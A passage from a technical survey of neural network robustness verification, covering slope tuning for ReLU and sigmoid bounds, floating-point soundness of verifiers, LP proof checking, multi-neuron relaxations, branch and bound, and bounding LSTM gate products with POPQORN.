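The inner minimum has a simple formula because L is linear in x. The verifier computes how this minimum changes with each slope, moves the slopes a small step in the direction that raises the minimum, and resets any slope that has left [0, 1] to the nearest end. In the example above, these steps lower λ from 1 toward 0.5. The search may miss the best slopes because the problem is not convex, but every setting along the way gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any time and keep the best bound so far.

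LeCates and Wu's tool, Luna, makes several choices that the basic method leaves open. It keeps separate slopes for the lower and upper output bounds, since the best values for the two usually differ. It also keeps separate slopes for the backward passes that tighten the bounds on intermediate layers. The search optimizes only the output bounds, so it can loosen an intermediate bound, which may make more ReLUs unstable and worsen later results. Luna avoids this by always using the tightest intermediate bound it has found. On a CPU, with 20 steps per search, Luna's average bounds were tighter than auto_LiRPA's on 5 of 11 sets of benchmarks, equal on 4 and slightly looser on 2.

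Tuning a sigmoid line is harder because changing the slope also requires a new intercept. Otherwise, the line could cross the curve and no longer bound it. In 2024, two groups solved this problem in different ways.

*Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searches over the points where the lines touch the curve. All neurons share a starting point and a multiplier. For each neuron, the method tries the tangent at the starting point, then repeatedly multiplies the position by the multiplier until the tangent is a valid bound. On [−1, 2], an upper tangent is valid only if it touches the sigmoid at about 0.49 or later. With a starting point of 0.2 and a multiplier of 1.5, the method would try 0.2, 0.3 and 0.45 before reaching a valid tangent at 0.675. An automatic configuration program called SMAC adjusts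 the starting point and multiplier separately for each input to raise the lower bound on the margin. The method improved this bound by 25% on average over the previous best and certified some inputs that earlier methods could not.

With only two numbers to set, this search cannot adapt each neuron independently. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, give every neuron its own slope, as α-CROWN does for ReLU. They found a formula for the intercept of the tangent with slope α. The sigmoid has slope α at the two points ±c, where

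c = arccosh(1/(2α) − 1).

The upper line touches the curve at c, so its intercept is σ(c) − αc. The lower line touches it at −c and has intercept σ(−c) + αc. For example, a slope of 0.197 gives c = 1 and an upper intercept of 0.534, which matches the tangent at 1 in the table.

The method, called α-sig, computes the permitted range of slopes before the search begins. On [−1, 2], the upper line's slope can range from 0.105, where the line touches the curve at 2, to about 0.236, where it touches the curve further left and also passes through the left endpoint. The lower line's slope can only range from 0.197 to 0.204. At each step, α-sig uses the sign of each neuron's coefficient to choose the upper or lower line. On randomly generated networks, the search converged smoothly to what appeared to be the best possible value.

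GenBaB, another framework from 2024, has adjustable bounds for other functions, including products of two variables. Later work tunes the bounding planes for LSTM gates in a similar way. Tools still differ in which bounds they can tune. Luna, released in 2026, can propagate bounds through sigmoids but tunes only the slopes of ReLUs.

### Rounding errors in the bounds

All of these proofs assume exact arithmetic. A computer rounds when it calculates u(x − l)/(u − l), so the resulting line may be slightly too low to bound the ReLU from above. DeepPoly therefore computes the chord's slope and intercept as intervals rounded outward, as it does for the coefficients in back-substitution.

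Sigmoid and tanh need a safeguard because the slope of a short chord is hard to compute accurately. In single precision, σ(1) and σ(1.000001) differ by about three times the gap between neighbouring representable numbers, so rounding can change the difference by almost a third. A line that starts at one endpoint with an inaccurate slope can cross the curve before it reaches the other endpoint. Singh and colleagues found that this happens frequently for small perturbations. DeepPoly detects such cases and replaces the lines with two constants, g(l) rounded down and g(u) rounded up. The resulting box is sound but loses the relation between the output and x.

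These measures account for rounding in the verifier, but the network it analyzes also rounds. GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly, allows for this by widening every product it computes by one unit in the last digit in both directions. According to its developers, the double-precision analysis covers networks that run in double precision and the single-precision analysis covers networks that run in single precision, regardless of the order in which either network does its additions.

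The order of additions can change the result. In double precision, adding 512 ones, then 2^53, then −2^53 gives 512. Adding 2^53 first, then the ones, then −2^53 gives 0, because rounding discards each 1. One of the hidden triggers Szász and colleagues built is a sum of this kind.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much GPUPoly's precautions lower its certification rate on five image classifiers. The table gives the percentage of all test images that each network classified correctly and GPUPoly certified.

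| Network | Double-precision analysis | Double-precision analysis, partly charged for single-precision rounding | Single-precision analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

Murray found that removing GPUPoly's allowance for the network's rounding did not change its verdict on any image in double precision. In single precision, GPUPoly certified almost no images on four of the five networks, partly because its own rounding errors build up during back-substitution. To separate this effect from the network's rounding, Murray kept the analysis in double precision and widened each product by the error that single precision would cause. This version still lost most of its certificates on three networks, even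 though it ignores some of the rounding in the network's additions and is therefore not sound for single precision.

Murray's own method computes how much rounding can change the network's outputs, then subtracts this amount from the margin. In its most precise setting, it kept at least 98.3% of its exact-arithmetic result on four of the networks and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. It uses a global bound on the network's sensitivity instead of DeepPoly's linear bounds, and it requires activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding. It therefore can't handle sigmoid and tanh, which standard LSTMs and GRUs use.

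Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT instead rounds its intervals outward.

For ordinary networks, the danger seems small. Murray attacked a certifier that uses exact arithmetic but doesn't account for the network's rounding errors. On three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only for perturbations of about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual radius, he found none among the test images.

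The result changed when Murray manipulated the weights, adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelling this amount at the output. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the large numbers magnified the rounding errors. The certifier still certified 9,549 test images, and for 24 of them Murray found a nearby image that the network put in a different class. A verifier that ignores rounding is therefore a poor safeguard against a network from an untrusted source.

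Rounding in the verifier itself can be even more harmful. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) describe a network with one input and two tiny weights of opposite sign, whose answer changes when the input crosses 0. An unverified certifier rounded the network's sensitivity down to 0, which would mean that no perturbation could change the answer. The correct calculation gave a bound of about 7.3 × 10^−12.

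### Linear programming solvers and checked proofs

Verifiers that call a linear programming solver have another source of error. Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic and accept small violations of the inequalities, so the minimum they report can be slightly higher than the true one. A verifier that uses the reported minimum as a lower bound on the margin may certify a false property.

Szász and colleagues tested several verifiers on an older attack by Zombori and colleagues, which causes numerical errors inside the verifier. DeepPoly withstood the attack on all of the first 100 MNIST test images, but RefinePoly did not. RefinePoly starts from DeepPoly's bounds and tightens them with a mixed-integer linear programming solver. Tightening the bounds this way can therefore lose DeepPoly's numerical guarantee.

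A verifier can recover the guarantee by checking the solver's answer. Suppose the LP is to minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b. Along with its solution, a solver can return a vector p of nonnegative weights, one for each inequality. If pᵀA = cᵀ, then every x that satisfies the inequalities also satisfies

cᵀx = pᵀAx ≥ pᵀb.

So pᵀb is a valid lower bound regardless of how the solver found p. The check requires only multiplication, addition and comparison, which a program can do exactly with fractions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses this check and shows that the check's running time grows linearly with the number of nonzero entries in A and the length of the fractions.

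A similar check can confirm that an LP has no solution, for instance after a verifier adds the condition that the margin is zero or less. By the Farkas lemma, it is enough to find nonnegative weights p with pᵀA = 0 and pᵀb > 0, because the inequalities would then imply 0 ≥ pᵀb, which is false. Marabou can produce proofs based on this lemma, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that its built-in checker also uses floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a separate checker in Imandra, a theorem prover with arbitrary-precision arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

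Checking individual proofs is easier than proving a whole verifier correct, because verifiers are large programs optimised for speed. But researchers have begun to verify parts of them. The automatic soundness proofs in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* hold for networks of any size, because they use a small symbolic network that represents every place where a rule such as DeepPoly's ReLU bounds could apply.

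*TorchLean* (2026) brings bound propagation into the proof assistant Lean. Its interval and CROWN-style analyses work on the same description of the network that the software executes, which removes the risk of errors in translating the network for a separate verifier. When another program supplies the bounds, a checker recomputes each step in Lean and rejects any that do not match. Murray also checked the theory behind his method with the Rocq theorem prover, but his experiments used a separate Python implementation without such a proof.

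## Precision on feedforward networks and what linear programming recovers

DeepPoly certified many more images than zonotopes did when Singh and colleagues first tested it, though not on every kind of network. They took the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, discarded those that a network misclassified, and counted how many of the rest each verifier could certify at a given radius ε. The networks had between 610 and 88,500 hidden neurons. Verifiers have improved a great deal since this 2019 study, so its percentages are mainly of historical interest.

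| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | DeepZ (zonotopes), % | DeepPoly, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, ReLU | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46 | 69 |
| MNIST, fully connected, ReLU | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58 | 79 |
| MNIST, fully connected, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23 | 80 |
| MNIST, fully connected, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, ReLU | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64 | 84 |
| MNIST, convolutional, ReLU | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79 | 78 |
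| MNIST, convolutional, ReLU | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37 | 43 |
| MNIST, convolutional, ReLU | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, ReLU | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33 | 40 |

The largest gains came on the sigmoid and tanh networks. On the convolutional networks, DeepZ did about as well as DeepPoly at the smaller radii and ran faster, taking 133 seconds per image on the largest network compared with DeepPoly's 400. Most of the coefficients in a convolutional network are zero because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer, and DeepZ handled this sparsity more efficiently. On fully connected networks, DeepPoly was faster, by up to seven times.

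DeepZ can certify some images that DeepPoly cannot because DeepZ's lower ReLU line has the chord's slope, u/(u − l), while DeepPoly's has slope 0 or 1. In the earlier one-neuron example, the margin is m = y − 0.5x + 0.25, with y = max(0, x) and x in [−1, 2]. Slopes 0 and 1 gave lower bounds of −0.75 and −0.25, so DeepPoly's proof failed. DeepZ's slope is 2/3, which gives m ≥ x/6 + 0.25 ≥ 0.083 and proves the property.

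Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly to prove that a network recognises one handwritten 3 at every rotation between −45 and 65 degrees, even if each pixel first changes by up to 0.001. A single box around all the rotated images was far too loose, so they divided the range into 220 half-degree steps and ran DeepPoly on each. This took about eight minutes in total.

### DeepPoly on a graphics processor

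Back-substitution takes up most of DeepPoly's running time. For a whole layer, it means multiplying matrices of coefficients, which graphics processors do quickly. GPUPoly, the verifier in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, also finds which earlier neurons each neuron depends on and multiplies only the corresponding blocks, so it skips most of the zero coefficients in a convolutional network. It was as precise as DeepPoly and at least 190 times faster than the CPU version, reaching 68,000 times faster on one network.

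The largest network in the GPUPoly study had 34 layers and almost a million neurons. It classified only 356 of 1,000 images correctly, and GPUPoly certified 229 of those at ε = 8/255. The median time per image was 34.5 milliseconds. The network's developers had trained it with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to verify but less accurate. Such networks have few unstable ReLUs, so GPUPoly can usually stop back-substitution early.

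GPUPoly took much longer on a more accurate network with 558,000 neurons, trained on adversarial examples, with a median time of 397 seconds. The network classified 823 of the 1,000 images correctly, and GPUPoly certified 648 of those, but at a radius about sixteen times smaller. How a network was trained can therefore affect running time more than its size does.

### One linear program for the whole network

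DeepPoly discards one of the two lower bounds on every unstable ReLU so that it can compute by substitution alone. A linear program can keep both. It has one variable for each neuron, and it minimises the margin subject to these constraints:

- each input lies within ε of its original value,
- each weighted sum satisfies its equation xᵢ = v + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, and
- each unstable ReLU output y, with pre-activation x in [l, u], satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

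A stable ReLU needs only the equation y = x or y = 0. Every computation the network can perform on the perturbation region satisfies these constraints, so the minimum margin under them is a sound lower bound on the true margin.

Back-substitution quickly bounds a looser version of this program, in which each unstable ReLU has only one lower line. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe back-substitution as a greedy method. It works one layer at a time, chooses each line by the sign of a coefficient and never revises its choice. An LP solver handles all the inequalities together, which takes longer.

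Keeping both lower lines also removes the need to choose a slope. Any line λx with λ between 0 and 1 is a weighted average of the lines 0 and x, so y ≥ λx follows from y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. So if the intermediate bounds stay the same, α-CROWN cannot find slopes that give a tighter bound than the LP. In the one-neuron example, the LP gives the exact minimum of 0.25.

The following example is part of a network from *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019). It has two inputs, a and b, which both range over [0, 1], and computes

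q = max(0, a − b)
s = a + b − q − 1
t = max(0, s)
v = (s + 2) − t + 1.

For an upper bound on v, DeepPoly needs a lower bound on t. It has already found that s lies in [−1.5, 1], so the area rule selects t ≥ 0. This gives

v ≤ s + 3 = a + b − q + 2 ≤ a + b + 2 ≤ 4.

The LP also includes the inequality t ≥ s, which gives v = s + 3 − t ≤ 3, the true maximum. If the property to prove were v < 3.5, DeepPoly would fail and the LP would succeed.

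| Method | Bounds on s | Bounds on v |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | [−1.5, 1] | [1.5, 4] |
| LP with both lower lines | [−1.5, 1] | [1.5, 3] |
| LP after exact refinement of s | [−1, 1] | [2, 3] |
| True range | [−1, 1] | [2, 3] |

The LP does not improve the lower bound on v, because that bound depends on the upper lines for q and t, which DeepPoly already uses. To tighten an upper line, a verifier has to narrow the interval used to compute it.

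### Refining the bounds inside the network

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can describe a ReLU exactly with one extra variable z, which must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·z, y ≤ x − l(1 − z).

These inequalities force y = 0 when z = 0 and y = x when z = 1. If z could take any value between 0 and 1, they would describe the same triangle as the LP. Requiring z to be 0 or 1 makes the description exact but the problem much harder, since a solver may have to try many combinations of zeros and ones.

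In the example, the LP's lower bound for s comes from the point a = b = 0, where the upper line allows q = 0.5 although the true value is 0. An MILP rules this out and raises the bound from −1.5 to −1. The narrower interval for s gives t a lower chord, which raises the lower bound on v from 1.5 to 2, its true minimum.

Singh and colleagues built the verifier RefineZono on this idea, starting from zonotopes. In fully connected MNIST networks, it refined the second to fourth layers with MILPs and the later ones with faster LPs. It focused on neurons with wide intervals and large outgoing weights, and usually limited the solver to about a second per neuron. The time limit does not affect soundness, because a solver that runs out of time can still return a valid bound.

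RefineZono certified more images than DeepPoly on six of ten networks and the same number on the other four. On an MNIST network with 610 neurons at ε = 0.02, it certified 67% of images, compared with 47% for DeepPoly, but took an average of 194 seconds per image instead of 0.2. On a network with 1,810 neurons at ε = 0.015, it certified 38% instead of 30% and took 826 seconds instead of 0.9. Solving LPs for every neuron of that network was slower still, taking more than 20 minutes per image before any MILP began.

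### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

For a single ReLU with a known interval, the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation. Salman and colleagues showed that this limits any verifier that relaxes each activation function separately, using only the interval of its pre-activation. Its bound cannot be better than that of the LP with the tightest relaxation of each function and the tightest intermediate bounds. This large family of verifiers includes DeepPoly, CROWN and zonotopes, as well as methods based on duality, which search for weights on the constraints instead of values for the neurons. Salman and colleagues proved that the duality-based methods reach the same limit.

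To test how much this limit matters in practice, they solved the LPs in full, for every intermediate bound as well as the final margins. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. "Proven errors" are test images that the network misclassifies, or for which an attack or an MILP solver found an adversarial example. The other columns give the share of images that each method failed to certify. The MILP solver had up to an hour per image.

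| Training | ε | Proven errors, % | Uncertified by MILP, % | Uncertified by full LP, % | Uncertified by greedy method, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16 | 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25 | 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| To improve the greedy bound | 0.1 | 14.45 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

The full LP certified about nine or ten percentage points more images than the greedy method on the first two networks, but a large gap remained. On the ordinary network, the LP left 26.41% of images uncertified. The MILP solver certified just under half of these, and most of the others were proven errors, which left 3.32% of all images undecided. The greedy method was Wong and Kolter's, which uses parallel lines like a zonotope, so DeepPoly's own distance from the LP may be smaller.

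Salman and colleagues also measured the largest radius that each method could certify, using ten images per dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times as large. They point out that a loose bound in an early layer loosens every later one, which can be a particular problem for very deep or recurrent networks.

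### Relaxing several neurons together

In the twelve-neuron network used to explain DeepPoly, the neurons x5 = max(0, x1 + x2) and x6 = max(0, x1 − x2) have a sum of at most 2, but DeepPoly and the LP both give an upper bound of 3. The bound is loose because both methods relax each ReLU separately. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both ReLUs output 1, but each upper line allows 1.5, and the LP lets both neurons take this value at once.

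In 2019, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, proposed k-ReLU, which relaxes k ReLUs jointly. For the pair above, it adds the inequality

2x5 + 2x6 − x3 − x4 ≤ 2.

Since x3 + x4 = 2x1, this means x5 + x6 ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2, which is exact. The same inequality lowers the bound on the output x11 from 5.5 to its true maximum of 5.

To find such inequalities, k-ReLU first bounds the sums and differences of the pre-activations in a group, which takes 3^k − 1 inequalities. It then splits this region into up to 2^k parts, one for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs, and computes the smallest convex shape that contains the results. The amount of computation grows exponentially with k, so groups have to be small. kPoly, the verifier built on this method, adds the new inequalities to the LP when DeepPoly alone fails. On 100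 regions of a convolutional MNIST network, the LP certified 20 with triangles and 35 with joint relaxations.

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) computes the joint relaxations faster by approximating the convex shape from lower-dimensional pieces. For groups of three ReLUs, this was about 200 times faster on average than the exact computation, and the resulting shapes were only a few percent larger. PRIMA can therefore use many more overlapping groups. The table compares the methods on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, using normally trained networks.

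| Hidden layers × neurons | ε | Correctly classified | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly | PRIMA | Upper limit for any verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 0.026 | 960 | 160 | 312 | 441 | 510 | 842 |
| 8 × 100 | 0.026 | 947 | 182 | 304 | 369 | 428 | 820 |
| 5 × 200 | 0.015 | 972 | 292 | 341 | 574 | 690 | 901 |
| 8 × 200 | 0.015 | 950 | 259 | 316 | 506 | 624 | 911 |

DeepPoly took less than a second per image, while PRIMA took between 159 and 395 seconds. PRIMA certified two to three times as many images, but on each network it failed to certify more than 200 others that might have been robust.

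PRIMA also handles sigmoid and tanh by dividing each neuron's interval in two and using DeepPoly's lines on each part. On a tanh network with 900 neurons, it certified 52 of 98 images at ε = 0.006, while DeepPoly certified 18. The average time rose from 0.4 seconds with DeepPoly to 183 seconds with PRIMA.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the limit without grouping neurons, by bounding a ReLU's output in terms of all the neuron's inputs instead of its pre-activation alone. In Müller and colleagues' comparison, a verifier of this kind certified 429 images on the 5 × 100 network, slightly fewer than kPoly, but took less than half the time.

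### What convex relaxations can express

A verifier's precision depends on both the function a network computes and how the network computes it. Baader and colleagues therefore asked which functions can be computed by at least one ReLU network for which a given relaxation finds the exact bounds on every input box. They considered continuous piecewise linear functions, the only kind that ReLU networks can compute.

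If a function of one variable only rises or only falls, some ReLU network computes it in a way that intervals can bound exactly. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can also handle every convex function of one variable, and multi-neuron relaxations can handle all functions of one variable. With two variables, single-neuron relaxations fail even on max(a, b), because no finite ReLU network computes it in a way that the triangle relaxation can bound exactly on every box.

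The usual network for the maximum computes b + max(0, a − b). If a and b range over [0, 1], the triangle's upper line gives

b + 0.5(a − b) + 0.5 = 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5 ≤ 1.5,

although the maximum is never above 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that a relaxation that also takes b into account can use the inequality max(0, a − b) ≤ 1 − b, which gives the exact bound.

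Mao and colleagues prove that multi-neuron relaxations can also have an arbitrarily large error, even with the tightest convex relaxation of each whole layer. In their example, the first layer's output (u₁, u₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1), which any convex relaxation must include. If the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, its true minimum is 1, but its value at the midpoint is 0. Multiplying the output by a constant makes the error as large as desired. Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem in general, unless the relaxation covers the whole network.

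One way around this result is to replace the network with an equivalent one that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Every ReLU network has such an equivalent, but Mao and colleagues' construction uses the exact bounds that the verifier is meant to compute. The practical alternative is to divide the problem into cases.

### Branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier picks an unstable ReLU and considers negative and positive pre-activations separately. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the verifier no longer has to relax it. In the example with inputs a and b, one split on the sign of a − b gives the exact range of s, because s equals a + b − 1 when a ≤ b and 2b − 1 when a ≥ b, and neither can fall below −1. But in the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every unstable ReLU.

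Branch-and-bound verifiers split a problem into cases, and fast bounds on each case can be more useful than very tight ones. Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA with β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on graphics processors, and neither was consistently better. β-CROWN certified more images on two CIFAR-10 networks (462 against 446, and 493 against 483), but on another, PRIMA certified 57 of 100 images and β-CROWN 43.

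Branch and bound has since become the leading approach. Mao and colleagues call it the most effective complete method, and the 2026 verification competition results support this. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved more than three times as many properties as SuperSimple, which uses similar bounds but never splits a problem. However, SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Linear bounds like DeepPoly's thus remain in use, mostly as the fast step inside a search.

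Tighter relaxations could still reduce the number of cases. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, branch and bound with the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than with a single-neuron relaxation, and they give an example in which it needs exponentially fewer than with DeepPoly. Computing that relaxation takes a lot of computation for large networks, so the reduction in cases may not justify it. Sigmoid and tanh are harder to split than ReLU because they are still curved on each part of the interval, so the verifier must still approximate them.

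## Why the gates of an LSTM are harder to bound

In the networks covered so far, every step is either a weighted sum, which DeepPoly handles exactly, or a function of a single neuron, which DeepPoly bounds with two lines. An LSTM also multiplies neurons together. Both factors vary over the perturbation region, so the verifier must bound the product above and below with planes instead of lines.

### The LSTM cell

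LSTM stands for long short-term memory, a design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. The cell passes two vectors from each time step to the next, the hidden state h and the cell state c. At step t, it takes the current input xₜ, such as one word or a short slice of sound, and computes four weighted sums from xₜ and the previous hidden state:

fₜ = W_f·(xₜ, hₜ₋₁) + b_f
iₜ = W_i·(xₜ, hₜ₋₁) + b_i
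gₜ = W_g·(xₜ, hₜ₋₁) + b_g
oₜ = W_o·(xₜ, hₜ₋₁) + b_o

It then updates the two states, multiplying vectors entry by entry:

cₜ = σ(fₜ)·cₜ₋₁ + σ(iₜ)·tanh(gₜ)
hₜ = σ(oₜ)·tanh(cₜ)

The sigmoid σ lies between 0 and 1, so each gate scales a quantity down. The forget gate σ(fₜ) sets how much of the old cell state remains. The input gate σ(iₜ) sets how much of the candidate value tanh(gₜ) is added to the cell state, and the output gate σ(oₜ) sets how much of the tanh of the new cell state appears in the hidden state. Suppose one entry of the old cell state is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −0.4. The new cell state is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. With an output gate of 0.7, the hidden state is 0.7·tanh(1.6), or about 0.65.

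DeepPoly can already handle part of this computation:

| Step | Kind of operation | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| fₜ, iₜ, gₜ, oₜ | weighted sum | exact |
| σ(fₜ)·cₜ₋₁ | gate product σ(x)·y | needs planes |
| σ(iₜ)·tanh(gₜ) | gate product σ(x)·tanh(y) | needs planes |
| cₜ as the sum of these two products | weighted sum | exact |
| σ(oₜ)·tanh(cₜ) | gate product σ(x)·tanh(y) | needs planes |
| class scores from the last hidden state | weighted sum | exact |

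In the gate products, x and y stand for whichever two quantities enter the product.

### Unrolling the cell

For a sequence of T inputs, writing out the T copies of the cell gives a deep feedforward network, except that inputs enter at every level instead of only at the bottom, and every copy has the same weights. Neither difference is a problem for DeepPoly, which only requires that each symbolic bound be written in terms of earlier neurons.

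Back-substitution starts from a class score and works backward in time. It replaces the last hidden state with planes in o_T and c_T, then replaces c_T with its definition and bounds the two products in it. Next, it writes the weighted sums in terms of x_T and the previous hidden state, and repeats these steps until only the inputs x₁ to x_T remain.

Sharing weights does not save much work, because the planes depend on the neurons' ranges, which differ at each time step. Each unit of the cell has three products per step, and each product needs a lower and an upper plane. An LSTM with 32 units and 14 time steps therefore needs 2,688 planes for a single input and a single radius ε.

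### The shape of the two products

DeepPoly's rules for sigmoid and tanh rely on each function being convex on one side of 0 and concave on the other. The gate products don't divide as simply into convex and concave regions.

Near the origin, σ(x)·tanh(y) is approximately y/2 + xy/4. The second term equals x²/4 along the line y = x, where the surface curves upward, and −x²/4 along y = −x, where it curves downward. A tangent plane at such a saddle point crosses the surface, so it cannot bound it from above or below. The surface has a different shape elsewhere, such as around x = 1, y = −1, where it curves upward in every direction.

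The product σ(x)·y has a saddle shape at every point because the determinant of its matrix of second derivatives is always negative. For a fixed x, the product is linear in y, so its second derivative in y is 0. Its mixed derivative is σ′(x), so the determinant is −σ′(x)².

A plane A·x + B·y + C that touches σ(x)·tanh(y) inside the rectangle must have the same slopes as the surface there:

σ′(x)·tanh(y) = A and σ(x)·(1 − tanh²(y)) = B.

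These equations mix exponentials in both variables. The best plane may also touch the surface on an edge or at a corner, so the applicable conditions are not known in advance. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe the search for a lower plane as a constrained problem with six unknowns: the plane's three coefficients, the two coordinates of a point and a multiplier for the constraint. They conclude that the best plane has no closed form.

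The rectangle can add to the loss of precision. In a one-cell example that Ryou and colleagues use, the input x ranges over [−1.2, 1.2], and for one unit i and g both equal x/2 + 1. The pair (i, g) therefore always lies on the diagonal of the square [0.4, 1.6] × [0.4, 1.6]. The planes must still be valid on the whole square, including points the network never reaches, such as the corner where i is small and g is large.

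### Bounding the factors separately

One way to avoid the two-variable problem is to bound σ(x) and tanh(y) with lines, as in a feedforward network, and then bound their product. McCormick's inequalities bound any product pq with p₁ ≤ p ≤ p₂ and q₁ ≤ q ≤ q₂. Since p − p₁ and q − q₁ are both at least 0, so is their product, and multiplying it out gives the first inequality below. The other three come from the other pairs of endpoints.

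pq ≥ p₁q + q₁p − p₁q₁
pq ≥ p₂q + q₂p − p₂q₂
pq ≤ p₂q + q₁p − p₂q₁
pq ≤ p₁q + q₂p − p₁q₂

Together, these bounds form the tightest convex relaxation of a product of two independent quantities. They are linear in p and q, but the verifier needs planes in x and y, and the conversion loses some precision.

Take the square on which x and y both range over [−1, 1]. Here p = σ(x) lies in [0.269, 0.731] and q = tanh(y) lies in [−0.762, 0.762]. The first inequality becomes

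pq ≥ 0.269q − 0.762p + 0.205.

The verifier replaces q with a lower line for tanh(y) because q's coefficient is positive, and p with an upper line for σ(x) because p's coefficient is negative. DeepPoly's lines are tanh(y) ≥ 0.420y − 0.342 and σ(x) ≤ 0.197x + 0.534, which give a lower plane of about −0.150x + 0.113y − 0.295. The second inequality gives a plane that is even lower at the centre of the square.

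The table compares this plane with three alternatives. The coefficients are rounded so the planes remain valid. The last column gives the average vertical distance between the lower and upper planes.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.557 | 0.557 | 1.114 |
| McCormick with DeepPoly's lines | −0.150x + 0.113y − 0.295 | 0.150x + 0.113y + 0.295 | 0.590 |
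| McCormick with the closest tangent lines | −0.180x + 0.220y − 0.196 | 0.180x + 0.220y + 0.196 | 0.392 |
| Planes fitted directly to the product | −0.110x + 0.270y − 0.177 | 0.110x + 0.270y + 0.177 | 0.354 |

No pair of planes can have a noticeably smaller average gap than the pair in the last row. The product is −0.557 at the corner (1, −1) and 0.205 at (−1, 1). A plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at these two corners, so a lower plane is at most −0.176 at the centre. By symmetry, an upper plane is at least 0.176 there. A plane's average height over the square equals its height at the centre, so the average gap is at least 0.352.

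Most of the loss in the second row comes from DeepPoly's loose lines for sigmoid and tanh on intervals that contain 0. With tighter lines, separate bounding leaves a gap only about 11% above the minimum. But this loss occurs in an LSTM three times per unit at every time step, and each loss widens the rectangles for the next step. The square is also unusually easy because its corners alone determine the smallest gap. On most rectangles, finding good planes takes a search or a longer calculation.

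### POPQORN: searching for each plane

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) was the first verifier to give guarantees for LSTMs. It extended CROWN's backward propagation to plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. To bound each gate product, POPQORN adjusts the three coefficients of a plane by gradient descent while keeping the plane on the correct side of the product's surface. A valid plane always exists, because constant planes at the product's minimum and maximum over the input rectangle are valid lower and upper bounds.

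POPQORN then substitutes these planes backward, as DeepPoly does with its lines. Suppose an upper bound on a class score contains the term w·hₜ. If w is positive, POPQORN replaces hₜ with its upper plane αoₜ + βcₜ + γ, and if w is negative, with its lower plane. The sign of the coefficient wβ on cₜ determines in the same way which planes replace the two products inside cₜ. Once only inputs remain, POPQORN maximises the expression with the same formula as DeepPoly, adding up the terms from every time step. The bound therefore holds even if every input in the sequence changes by up to ε at once.

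POPQORN uses binary search to find the largest radius ε it can certify. Each new ε changes the ranges of the gates, so POPQORN has to refit all the planes. On a server with 16 graphics processors, 1,000 inputs took about 4 hours for LSTMs with 4 time steps and a day for LSTMs with 14.

Ko and colleagues tested LSTMs that read an MNIST image in 4, 7 or 14 pieces. The table shows average radii for cells with 32 units. The attack gives an upper limit on the true radius because it produces a misclassified input.

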